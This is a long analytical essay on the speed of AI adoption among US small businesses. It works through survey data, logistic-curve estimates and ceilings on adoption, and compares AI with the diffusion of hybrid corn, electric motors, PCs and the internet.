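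Outright refusals to use AI are easy to find in the written answers to the 2024 survey that the San Francisco Fed analysed. Some respondents wrote theirs in capital letters, and one called AI "super creepy" and said customers wanted a human. Others doubted its accuracy or objected to its use of other people's intellectual property. Among psychotherapists and others in health care and social services, some considered AI unethical or were held back by privacy rules, while others had already built it deeply into their practices.

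Polite refusal probably explains less of the "not applicable" group in the 2025 survey, because owners who disliked AI could choose a separate answer, and 30 percent of those with no plans did. Most likely, many owners see a small benefit and don't know enough to look for a bigger one. If so, many of these firms could still adopt AI once someone shows them a use, which would raise the ceiling on adoption. Growth since the supplement doesn't prove this, because all the new users could be firms that had planned to start or were unsure.

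An experiment could separate the explanations better than another survey. Researchers could take a few thousand owners who answered "not applicable", show a random half how firms in their trade use AI, and check six months later which owners had started using it. If lack of knowledge were the obstacle, more of the owners who saw the examples would start. If AI had little work to do in these firms, or the owners didn't want it, the two groups would start at similar rates.

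### What slows small firms down and what helps them

Learning to use AI costs time before it saves any. A simple formula shows why this can weigh more on a small firm:

Weeks to recover the time = hours to learn and set up ÷ (number of workers × hours each saves per week)

If one person spends 20 hours finding and setting up a tool that saves each worker half an hour a week, an owner who works alone needs 40 weeks to get the time back, while a firm with ten workers needs four. Economists call the 20 hours a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with the number of users. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) includes a fixed cost of this kind in its model of how firms choose AI.

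The formula fits deep use better than casual use. Most firms that use AI changed nothing to start, so the fixed effort may have been an evening or two. That would help explain why adoption varies so little with size below about 50 employees. Connecting AI to bookings or invoices takes more work, and a sole owner has nobody to share it with.

Data can be the next obstacle. A builder who keeps receipts in a shoebox has to digitise them before AI can do much of the bookkeeping. In health care, respondents told the San Francisco Fed that tools meeting US patient-privacy rules were mostly priced for large organisations. A supplier can handle much of this for its customers. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. The platform supplied the models and much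 of the data, so sellers did not need their own. Among the sellers that used the system, the smallest had the largest proportional gains.

The SBCS shows that firms face different difficulties once they start using AI. Among employers planning to use it, 54 percent were struggling to find tools that met their needs, and 37 percent cited the time required to set AI up or train employees. Among those already using it, 46 percent cited accuracy and 43 percent the work of adapting tools. Accuracy differs from the other difficulties because someone has to check the output every time, and adding workers doesn't reduce the work in each check. A precision machine shop told the Reserve Banks that its parts had to be perfect and that AI was still too unpredictable to trust fully.

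Money is a smaller obstacle for ordinary tools. Egan, Russel and colleagues (*Competition in Generative AI*, 2026) used card data for 174 million US consumers and found that nearly all who paid for a major generative AI service were on plans of $30 a month or less. Small firms can buy similar plans, and the median paying firm at Chase spent about $30 a month in 2025. If an owner's time is worth $50 an hour, the 20 hours in the example cost $1,000, enough for nearly three years of a $30 subscription. Some owners still told the Reserve Banks that AI was too expensive. The San Francisco Fed researchers couldn't tell whether these owners had overlooked the free versions or found them inadequate.

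Low prices make AI services easy to drop as well as to try, because an owner who has spent $30 has little reason to persist through a disappointing first month. Egan and colleagues found that the major providers kept only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next, partly because people switch between services.

### New firms that start with AI

A technology can also spread without any existing firm adopting it, if new firms use it more than those that close. Suppose 10 percent of firms close each year and the same number open, and that 40 percent of the new firms use AI, compared with 15 percent of those closing. The adoption rate then rises by 0.1 × (40 − 15), or 2.5 percentage points a year. These numbers are invented, but turnover on this scale could account for a meaningful part of the 7.3-point rise in the BTOS over 46 weeks.

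Generative AI may also cause more firms to open. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, used more than 12 million Chinese firm registrations from 2021 to 2024. The researchers divided the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about five square kilometres each. They counted a cell as having local AI skills if someone there had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They then compared cells with and without such patents in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This design, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected the whole city equally in a given quarter, such as a local recession.

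After the release, cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across the country, that comes to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms. The whole increase came from small firms, defined here as those with registered capital under 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000). Fewer large firms opened. The new firms had smaller founding teams and fewer shareholders, and more of their founders were first-time entrepreneurs. Retail, business services and online platforms gained the most.

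The timing is a problem because China began to abandon its strict Covid controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Reopening could have led to many new small service businesses in busy districts, where companies also file patents. The best evidence against this explanation is a placebo test in which Cai and colleagues replaced AI patents with other patents. Districts with many other patents should have recovered from Covid in much the same way, but the effect largely disappeared in this test. The original result also held when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

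The direction of the effect is more certain than the 6.0 percent estimate. If some founders would have registered a firm anyway and only chose a cell with more AI skills nearby, the comparison wrongly counts their firms as additional ones. If ChatGPT also helped founders in cells without patents, the total is too low. The registration records don't show whether any of these firms used AI, so the researchers infer it from where and when the firms appeared and what they did.

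The extra firms affect the adoption rate less than the AI habits of new firms in general do. If new firms are normally 10 percent of the total each year, a 6 percent increase adds 0.6 firms for every 100. Even if they all used AI, a national rate of 25 percent would rise by less than half a point in a year. In the earlier example, ordinary new firms added five times as much. New firms that bank with Chase have already become more likely to pay for AI in their first month.

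The BTOS may miss some of this change. If AI lets a founder manage without hiring a first employee, the business remains a non-employer, which the survey excludes.

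## Turning adoption rates into a speed

AI use among US employer firms rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between 16 November 2025 and 4 October 2026, according to the BTOS waves that Kent Applied lists. Whether that is fast depends on the measure. The table below compares four measures over this period and over the year to September 2025, when the rate rose from 5.7 to 9.6 percent under the Census Bureau's earlier production wording. In the formulas, p₁ and p₂ are the starting and ending adoption rates, T is the years between them (0.88 for the newer period), and K is the ceiling, set here at 100 percent.

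| Measure | Formula | Year to September 2025 | November 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points a year | (p₂ − p₁) / T | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Percentage growth a year | (p₂ / p₁)^(1/T) − 1 | 68% | 49% |
| Share of remaining non-users who start each year (net) | 1 − ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))^(1/T) | 4% | 10% |
| Logistic slope | [ln(p₂ / (K − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (K − p₁))] / T | 0.56 | 0.50 |

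Adoption was more than twice as fast in the newer period when measured in percentage points a year or by the share of non-users who started. It was clearly slower when measured by percentage growth, and hardly changed when measured by the logistic slope. The question wording differed between the two periods, which may affect every comparison, but the measures would disagree even if the wording had stayed the same.

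Percentage growth looks large when the starting share is small. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the share of S&P 500 companies that had integrated AI deeply or used it in production more than quadrupled, from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. That share could quadruple only once more, to 84 percent, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

Measured in percentage points a year, adoption looks faster in the middle of the curve than at either end, even though the slope parameter is constant. With a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 100 percent, the adoption rate climbs by about 4.5 points a year when it is at 10 percent, 12.5 points at 50 percent, and 4.5 points at 90 percent.

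The share of non-users that start each year is useful to training programmes and others trying to reach the remaining firms. But it rises as adoption spreads, from about 5 percent a year to 25 percent between the first two of those stages. It also counts every non-user as a possible adopter.

The logistic slope is constant along an S-curve, but it is misleading when adoption doesn't follow that curve or the assumed ceiling is wrong.

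### What a slope of 0.50 implies

The logistic curve rests on a simple assumption about growth:

gain per year = slope × p × (1 − p/K)

Plotting ln(p/(K − p)) instead of p turns the S-curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend. For the BTOS, with a ceiling of 100 percent:

ln(0.246/0.754) − ln(0.173/0.827) = −1.120 + 1.565 ≈ 0.444

0.444 / 0.88 ≈ 0.50 a year

The logarithm is zero at 50 percent adoption, so the line has to rise another 1.120 from its October 2026 value. That takes about 2.2 years, which puts 50 percent adoption near the end of 2028. Going from 10 to 90 percent requires a rise of 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, which takes about 8.7 years.

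This calculation uses only two of the 24 waves. A line fitted through all of them also gives 0.50, but the first 12 waves give 0.39 and the last 12 give 0.65. Projecting from October 2026 puts adoption at 50 percent in August 2029 at the slower rate or June 2028 at the faster one. Firms may have sped up, but the survey may also explain some of the difference. The AI supplement may have raised the earliest readings, which would make the first slope too low, and a new sample of firms began answering in July.

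With 20,000 answers a wave, sampling error could also move the end-of-2028 date by about three months in either direction, at 90 percent confidence. Like the margins for single waves, this figure is a minimum.

The uncertainty is much larger over a short period. In February 2026 the rate was 17.5 percent, only 0.2 percentage points higher than in the same panel 12 weeks earlier. A logistic curve fitted to those two readings would reach 50 percent in about 2051.

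### Comparing slopes under two wordings

The production series covers two years, long enough to check whether its slope was steady. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that adoption rose 2.3 points between October 2023 and October 2024 and 4.0 points over the following year. Subtracting these gains from the final rate of about 10 percent gives rates of 3.7, 6 and 10 percent for the three Octobers, and slopes of 0.51 and 0.55 for the two years. The slope changed little even though the yearly gain in points nearly doubled.

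Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the same series and found that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. An S-curve with a constant logistic slope also steepens at this stage, but by less. Poleg's lines imply that the logistic slope rose from roughly 0.25 at about 5 percent adoption to roughly 0.6 at about 8 percent.

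The two results differ because the rate rose from 3.7 to 5.4 percent in the first five months and then hardly changed until the autumn. A yearly comparison doesn't show that pause. Poleg calls the breakpoint exploratory because it came from searching the data for the best fit.

The slope of 0.56 in the last year of the production wording is close to the 0.50 under the any-function wording, as one would expect if firms had kept adopting at about the same pace and more of them were simply counted under the new question. The change of wording raised the national odds of use (users divided by non-users) from about 0.11 to 0.21. If the broader question always multiplied the odds by the same number, it would raise the line without changing its slope.

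The multiplier varies by industry. By Allen's figures, it is about 1.7 in professional services and 2.8 in manufacturing. The two periods also don't overlap, so adoption may have slowed even though the slopes are similar. The new wording could have hidden a slowdown if, for instance, office uses were spreading faster than production uses.

The two series may also have different ceilings. If only 20 percent of firms could ever use AI in production, the old slope would be 0.84 instead of 0.56. The similarity between the slopes is a reason to take 0.5 seriously as a rough speed, but not to join the two series.

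Differences in averaging matter less. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that Allen's rates are averages of four waves, while the newer sum uses single waves. Comparing the first four waves under the new wording with the last four gives 0.51.

### The smallest firms

The same method works for firms of different sizes, though less precisely. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, an analysis of BTOS data that the Census Bureau released on 7 May 2026, provides the starting rates below. The later rates are the six-wave averages that Willison calculated from the Bureau's size-class file. These averages are dated here to the middle of the six waves. The slopes and dates assume a ceiling of 100 percent.

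| Employees | Wave ending 19 April 2026 (%) | Average centred on 30 August 2026 (%) | Logistic slope | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 0.71 | Spring 2028 |
| 5–9 | 19.5 | 21.1 | 0.27 | Mid-2031 |
| All firms | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.57 | Autumn 2028 |

The three-year gap between the two smallest classes is weak evidence of a real difference, because the date for firms with five to nine employees is almost useless. If about a sixth of respondents are in that class, a wave contains about 3,300 such firms, and the 90 percent margin of error on the slope is at least ±0.21. The class would reach 50 percent in 2029 at the top of that range and in the late 2040s at the bottom.

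A slope of 0.27 is also hard to detect over a few months. It would raise a rate of 19.5 percent by about 1.6 points in 20 weeks, which is roughly the margin of error for the difference between two waves in this class. That fits the U.S. Census Bureau's report in May of no significant change for firms with fewer than 20 employees.

The estimate for firms with one to four employees is firmer, with a margin of about 0.12. The new sample in July could have inflated it, but an earlier reading suggests that much of the rise was under way before then. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* quotes an analysis by the office company WeWork that put AI use among these firms at 20.8 percent in July. Its national rate, 21.7 percent, matches the wave that ended on 28 June, so those answers came from the old sample. From April to June, the slope was about 0.59.

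### Why the early curve can't reveal its ceiling

All the dates so far assume that every firm will eventually use AI. Curves with a ceiling below 100 percent fit the data almost equally well. Each row of the next table shows a curve that passes through 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in October 2026.

| Ceiling (%) | Logistic slope | October 2027 (%) | October 2028 (%) | Reaches 90% of its ceiling |
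|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 35 | 47 | Spring 2033, at 90% |
| 65 | 0.59 | 34 | 43 | Spring 2031, at 58.5% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 33 | 40 | Start of 2030, at 45% |

A lower ceiling gives a steeper slope, because the same gain covers more of the distance to the ceiling. It also means that adoption levels off years earlier and at a lower rate. Someone who says that small firms will "finish" adopting AI by 2030 may therefore be predicting less adoption than someone who says 2033.

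Halfway through the observed period, the three curves are less than 0.2 points apart, well inside the half-point margin for one wave. Early in adoption, the ceiling has little effect on growth because its term in the formula, 1 − p/K, is close to 1 for any high ceiling. The two waves after the fit don't distinguish the curves either. The curves with ceilings of 50 and 100 percent both predict 25.3 percent for 1 November 2026, and the survey found 25.0 percent, under its "Super Intelligence" wording.

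The data count against very low ceilings. The six-wave averages rose by 1.0, 1.9 and then 2.5 points, so the gains were still growing when the rate was around 22 percent. If the slope was constant, gains should shrink once the rate passes half its ceiling, so the ceiling should be above about 44 percent.

Owners' answers give another rough estimate of the ceiling on adoption. In LendingTree's analysis, 61.6 percent of firms with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their business. In the Census supplement, 56.2 percent of all firms had no plans, so about 35 percent of all firms had no plans and thought AI didn't apply to them. If those firms never adopted AI and all the others did, the ceiling would be about 65 percent. However, some of the 35 percent will probably adopt it eventually, and some of the other firms never will.

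A single ceiling may not describe the whole economy well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Only 8.4 percent of firms in accommodation and food services used AI in the April 2026 wave.

If the ceiling were 80 percent for half of firms and 20 percent for the rest, the national ceiling would be 50 percent. National adoption could then slow once the first group neared its ceiling, even while adoption by restaurants and hotels was still speeding up. Adding different S-curves doesn't generally produce another logistic curve.

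### Firms that stop using AI

The BTOS rate shows net adoption, the firms that start minus the firms that stop. Gross adoption counts only the starts. To get from one to the other, add back the users that left:

gross gain = net gain + (adoption rate × share of users that stop)

Between November 2025 and October 2026, the adoption rate averaged about 21 percent and rose at 8.3 percentage points a year. If 14 percent of users stopped each year, the same as the share of paying firms that lapsed in Intuit's records, then 2.9 percent of all firms stopped each year and 11.2 percent must have started. Those starting were about 14 percent of non-users a year, rather than the 10 percent in the first table.

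Turnover could be much higher. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites data from ActivTrak, a workplace-software company that tracked more than 120,000 workers and found that 82 percent of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next. If firms stopped using AI at a rate of 18 percent a quarter, gross adoption would be about 23 points a year. That is an extreme case for firms, because a business can keep using AI when one employee stops, and some users who stop in one quarter probably return in another.

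The rate at which firms stop using AI affects the ceiling on adoption as well as its speed. If a constant 14 percent of non-users started each year and a constant 14 percent of users stopped, the adoption rate would settle at 50 percent. Even if every firm tried AI at some point, only half would be using it at any given time. Persuading more users to stay would raise that ceiling, as would persuading more non-users to start.

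Few firms seem to have given up AI for good because it disappointed them. In LendingTree's analysis, 3.2 percent of firms with no plans to use AI said that earlier use had not met their expectations, or just under 2 percent of all firms. The figure excludes firms that stopped for other reasons and firms that were unsure whether they would return. To measure gross adoption properly, the Census Bureau could publish how many firms in each panel switched from yes to no, or from no to yes, between consecutive responses.

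### Why the slope can change

The slope can change a lot from year to year, as the bank records of Wheat and colleagues show. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the slope for the share of small firms banking with Chase that pay for generative AI was 1.85 between 2022 and 2023, 0.54 the next year and 0.71 the year after. A curve fitted to 2022 and 2023 would have predicted that 61 percent of these firms would pay in 2025, but the actual share was 12 percent.

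The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, which made a new kind of product available for about $20 a month. Another change in price or quality could cause a similar jump. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites research on computer vision that found most possible uses of AI were not worthwhile if a firm had to build its own model. Some of those uses become worthwhile when a supplier sells a ready-made model.

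Better models can also raise the ceiling on adoption. A precision workshop that finds AI too unreliable today has no reason to adopt it yet, so it isn't a slow adopter. If accuracy improved enough, the workshop would become a possible user, and a curve fitted to earlier data would underestimate growth.

The slope could also fall, for example if suppliers raise their prices or if the remaining non-users are harder to persuade than the firms that adopted first. A fitted curve shows only what would happen if the conditions of the fitting period continued.

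### Checking a published projection

These questions catch most of the mistakes above:

- Which measure of speed is behind the claim, and do the other three agree?
- Do the first and last figures come from the same question, the same kind of sample and the same kind of average?
- How far ahead does the forecast go, compared with the length of the data? ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quotes a June 2025 note from the bank UBS predicting that the BTOS rate would soon cross 10 percent. It was at about 10 percent by September, but a forecast of a few months is much easier than one of several years.
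- What ceiling did the forecaster assume, and how far does the date move if the ceiling is halved?
- Is there a range for sampling error, especially for a single size class or industry?
- Does the rate count current users, or every firm that has ever tried AI?
- Did a new product, a price cut or a new survey sample arrive during the fitting period?
- What would the next few readings have to be for the projection to be wrong? A curve through the two BTOS figures implies a rate of 29 or 30 percent in early April 2027, whether the ceiling is 50 or 100 percent. A reading of 26 percent would mean that adoption had slowed, and one of 33 percent that it had sped up.

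## Comparing the speed with earlier technologies

A slope of about 0.5 a year for AI use among US firms is hard to judge without the slope for another technology. There is plenty of data on earlier technologies, but the people who collected it counted acres, horsepower, households, workers or firms, depending on what they could get. A fair comparison needs the same unit, threshold of use, kind of start date and measure of speed, and few published comparisons have all four.

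### How a mismatch changes the answer

Early estimates of AI use depend heavily on these choices. The 2018 Annual Business Survey went to more than 850,000 US firms, and 69 percent responded. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the survey to estimate that just under 6 percent of firms had at least one of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition, in 2017. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18 percent, because most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI.

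In the eight years to the end of 2025, the share of firms using AI rose from under 6 to 18 percent, and those firms' share of employment rose from 18 to 32 percent. Comparing the earlier employment-weighted rate with the later firm-weighted rate would wrongly suggest no growth, because both are 18 percent.

The starting point also depends on how much use counts as adoption. The 2017 rate includes the 1.1 percent of firms that were only testing AI. Only 2.2 percent used it in more than a quarter of their production, so counting only those firms would cut the rate by more than half.

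AI adoption can look fast or slow depending on the start date. Wheat and colleagues give the exact 2017 rate as 5.8 percent. Between then and October 2026, when the rate was 24.6 percent, the logistic slope is about 0.18 a year, roughly a third of the slope since November 2025.

But that calculation also combines answers to two different survey questions. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, warn that "AI-related technologies" may cover more than later questions about AI, since early voice recognition often used methods that nobody would now call AI. The BTOS found a rate of only 3.7 percent in September 2023, so a combined series would show AI use falling over the years in which ChatGPT appeared.

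Measuring adoption from November 2022 makes sense for generative AI but is less suitable for the BTOS, because some of the firms counted in 2026 were using machine learning long before ChatGPT. Comparing logistic slopes, a method economists took largely from a study of corn, avoids this problem because it needs no launch date.

### Corn, coal and steel

Hybrid corn, made by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year because seed saved from the harvest loses much of the advantage. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and in smaller crop districts, and described each curve by its origin, slope and ceiling. This let him distinguish areas that started late from those that adopted slowly. Griliches (1960) reported similar S-shaped patterns for farm machines such as corn pickers and balers, and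 for doctors' use of new drugs.

In Iowa, hybrids went from under 10 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to over 90 percent four years later, a slope of at least 1.1 and more than twice the current slope for AI in US firms. As Stokey (2018) notes, the data measure the share of acreage, not of farms. A farmer who tried the new seed on one field in ten added only a tenth of the farm to the total, so a share above 90 percent means that Iowa's farmers went from trying hybrids to relying on them within a few years. They could test the seed cheaply, see the result at harvest and plant more the next spring without reorganising the farm.

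The choice of measure was open to debate even for corn. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) used newer data and alternative measures of speed to reassess how far profitability explained the differences between states.

Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) tracks the spread of 12 innovations, such as the continuous mining machine, among the major firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Mansfield counted a firm as soon as it had introduced the innovation, much as the BTOS counts a firm that uses AI in any function. On average, half the firms had adopted an innovation 7.8 years after the first firm did, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. Adoption was faster when an innovation was more profitable and required a smaller investment.

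If the first adopter was one of 20 firms, taking 7.8 years to reach half of them implies a slope of about 0.38. At the current AI slope of 0.50, the same increase would take about six years. AI adoption is therefore a little faster than Mansfield's average and well within his range.

Mansfield studied large firms, so the fairest comparison is with the largest BTOS size class. In that class, 40.7 percent of firms used AI in the survey waves up to early October 2026. At that year's pace, the share would reach half during 2027, less than five years after ChatGPT's release. But many very large firms had a head start because they already used older kinds of AI in 2017.

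US official statistics offer little basis for comparing small firms' uptake of AI with their uptake of earlier technologies. According to Dinlersoz and colleagues, the Census Bureau's only dedicated survey of business technology ran in 1988, 1991 and 1993 and covered manufacturing. NFIB's *Small Business and Technology* (2025) found that 82 percent of small employers had a website, including 75 percent of those with one to nine employees. A figure for a single year can't show how quickly websites spread, since 82 percent could follow thirty years of steady growth or a quick rise that ended in 2005.

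### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors are the standard example of slow diffusion. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used them to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. The energy researcher Warren Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, dates the first use of a motor in a factory to about 1883. By his figures, the electric share of the horsepower available to drive machinery was 4.8 percent in 1899, 24.7 percent in 1909, 53.1 percent in 1919 and 78.4 percent in 1929.

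Over those thirty years, the slope was about 0.14. It was steeper at first, at 0.19 between 1899 and 1909, when the motors' share was in the range that AI use has now reached among US firms. AI use is therefore growing about two and a half times as fast as the motors' share did then.

Horsepower is an awkward unit, however, because it gives the most weight to the biggest factories and measures the extent of use rather than first use. It also exaggerates the later growth. A motor that drove a group of machines could be fairly small, since the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Giving every machine its own motor often took five to seven times as much total capacity.

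A factory with 100 horsepower of steam engines and 100 horsepower of shared electric motors is half electric. If the owner replaces the shared motors with individual ones totaling 500 horsepower, the factory becomes 83 percent electric, although no machine has switched from steam.

Small workshops may well have switched to electricity faster than the national share suggests, because buying it was usually cheaper than running a small steam engine. They could pay for it monthly, as firms now do for software, instead of buying expensive equipment. In 1891, an engineer quoted a common price of $6 per horsepower per month, and calculated that five horsepower cost no more than the wages of the man who would otherwise tend the engine.

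### PCs and the internet among people

The best-known comparison for generative AI concerns people, not firms. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modelled their questions on those of a government survey that had asked Americans about computers since 1984. They counted years from the first mass-market product, and chose the IBM PC of August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. (They partly relied on ChatGPT's own answers about which dates to use.)

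By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The PC had reached 20 percent after three years, and the internet 20 percent after two. Rates at work were much closer, with 27 percent of workers using generative AI after two years and 25 percent using computers after three. Most of the difference from computers came from use outside work, where the rates were 34 percent for generative AI and 5 percent for computers.

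The start date affects this comparison too. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then would make 1984 the seventh year of the PC rather than the third, and the uptake of generative AI at work would also look much faster by comparison.

Later estimates suggest faster adoption of AI. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts use in late 2024 at 45 percent and concludes that adoption at work has been faster than the PC's, whereas the working paper had called it equally fast. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* rises from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

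Whether generative AI spread much faster than the internet depends on the measure of speed. Generative AI passed 60 percent of adults in about three and a half years, while the internet took about seven. But AI's slope since 2024 is 0.40, close to the internet's 0.36 between years two and seven. AI's advantage came from its very fast start, when nearly everyone already had the device and connection that early internet users had to buy.

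Internet use grew more slowly after it reached 60 percent. It took about two more decades to reach 90 percent, at a slope of roughly 0.09. Generative AI use has only just reached the level at which growth in internet use slowed.

The slope for use at work is much less certain. Quality Digest reports that the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 33.3 to 37.4 percent in the year to August 2025, a slope of 0.18. The same survey's slope for the year to November is about 0.42. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also notes that one recent survey shows a fall in use at work, while two others show continued growth.

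### The slopes in one table

All the slopes below assume a ceiling of 100 percent. The most reliable comparisons are between rows that count similar things.

| Technology | What the share counts | Period | Rise (%) | Logistic slope | Years from 10 to 90% at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI of any kind | US employer firms | Nov 2025 – Oct 2026 | 17.3 to 24.6 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Mansfield's 12 innovations | Major firms in four US industries | 7.8 years on average | 5 (assumed) to 50 | 0.38 | 12 |
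| Generative AI | US adults aged 18–64 | Q3 2024 – Q2 2026 | 44.6 to 61.8 | 0.40 | 11 |
| Internet | US population | 1997–2002 | 20 to 60 | 0.36 | 12 |
| PC | US adults aged 18–64 | 1984–2003 | 20 to 70 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Hybrid corn | Corn acreage in Iowa | 1935–1939 | 10 to 90 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Electric motors | Horsepower in US factories | 1899–1929 | 4.8 to 78.4 | 0.14 | 31 |

The rows cover periods of very different lengths. The AI row for firms covers less than a year, and the rate of adoption could change as much as it did for the internet. The electric motor row covers three decades, so it includes the later years, when adoption was slow.

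*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates how long after its invention each of 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. In Griliches's terms, this lag concerns the origin of the adoption curve rather than its slope. A chatbot that people in most countries could open within months of its release continues the long trend towards shorter lags. But the lag depends on the start date, and counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s would give AI a lag of more than 60 years.

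### Why depth came later

Unlike hybrid corn, which needed no changes to the farm, electric motors eventually needed a new kind of factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes earlier factories, where a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows below the shafts, and the whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were running.

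At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Then they used smaller motors to drive groups of machines. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and let in more light only once each machine had its own motor. Separate motors didn't become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War, more than thirty years after the first factory motor.

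The gains came mostly from the new layout, not from cheaper power. Energy for driving machinery was usually only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large saving on energy barely lowered the total. The US Government Printing Office, by contrast, raised its pressroom's output by 15 percent after switching from belts to individual motors.

Other investments had to come first. Manufacturers had designed their machine tools for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. Many owners also had factories that still worked well, and would have lost money by tearing them down to suit a new power source.

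Productivity statistics reflect the delay. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent afterwards. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50 percent in the next ten years. The economic historians David and Wright combine labor and capital, and find that productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity wasn't the only cause, since big companies under professional managers were also spreading.

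Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a general explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new technology often requires investment that statistics miss, such as training and better ways of working. Suppose ten people in a small firm produce $20,000 of services a week, and one of them spends two months reorganising the bookings around AI. Output falls to $18,000 while the hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The reorganisation is valuable, but it isn't counted as output. If the new system later raises output to $22,000, measured productivity will be 10 percent higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J.

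Electrification only partly fits this explanation. Output per unit of capital fell and then recovered, but output per hour kept growing throughout, at a slower rate.

### What a subscription removes and what it leaves

A subscription avoids most of the delay of buying equipment. It also largely avoids the wait for old equipment to wear out, because a chatbot can run alongside it. That wait can be long even in small firms. In the NFIB survey, 29 percent of small employers said their most sophisticated technology lasts 6 to 10 years, and another 14 percent said it lasts more than 10. Some owners don't have to choose AI at all. Of those using it, 44 percent said it was now part of products they already had.

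But firms still need time to learn, set up and check the tool, and buying a subscription doesn't reorganise their work. In the Census supplement, 64 percent of AI-using firms had changed nothing about the business. They are roughly like a factory owner who put in a motor but kept the shafts, although a firm with very simple work may have little to reorganise.

In 1891, firms could also avoid the cost of an engine by renting electricity, but electric motors didn't supply half of factory horsepower until about 1919. Easy access speeds up first use much more reliably than it speeds up extensive use.

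Websites followed a similar pattern in small firms. Thirty years after the internet opened to business, 82 percent of small employers have a website, but only 19 percent of those, or about 16 percent of all small employers, accept payments through it. Many of the rest have no need to, such as a plumber who takes payment at the door, so the share of firms that ever make deeper use of a technology can be far smaller than the share that ever adopt it.

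### "Unprecedented speed" or the usual pace

Wheat and colleagues write that falling costs have given AI an "unprecedented speed of diffusion" among small businesses compared with electricity, PCs and the internet, but their benchmarks don't measure small businesses. For electricity, they cite farm households, only 20 percent of which had power more than 30 years after cities did. Much of that delay came from supply, because a farm couldn't adopt electricity until a power line reached it. Their PC and internet figures count people. They also describe the PC's rise from 20 to 70 percent as use at work, but Bick and colleagues give those figures for use anywhere.

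One of their benchmarks, for industrial robots, does count firms. Only 2 percent of US firms had adopted these robots by 2018, decades after their introduction. But most firms have no use for robots, so the low rate reflects how few firms could use them more than how quickly those firms adopted them.

The paper's own data don't show record speed either. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 17.7 percent of the small firms that bank with Chase had ever paid for AI. Three years after the PC's launch, 20 percent of people had adopted it. This comparison sets firms against people and leaves out free AI use, but it follows from the paper's choice of benchmarks. The slope for the Chase firms from January 2023 to December 2025 was about 0.47, which is steeper than the early internet's slope among people but less than half that of hybrid corn in Iowa. To show that small firms are taking up AI at unprecedented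 speed, one would need to know how fast they took up the internet, which, unlike corn seed, is a general-purpose technology.

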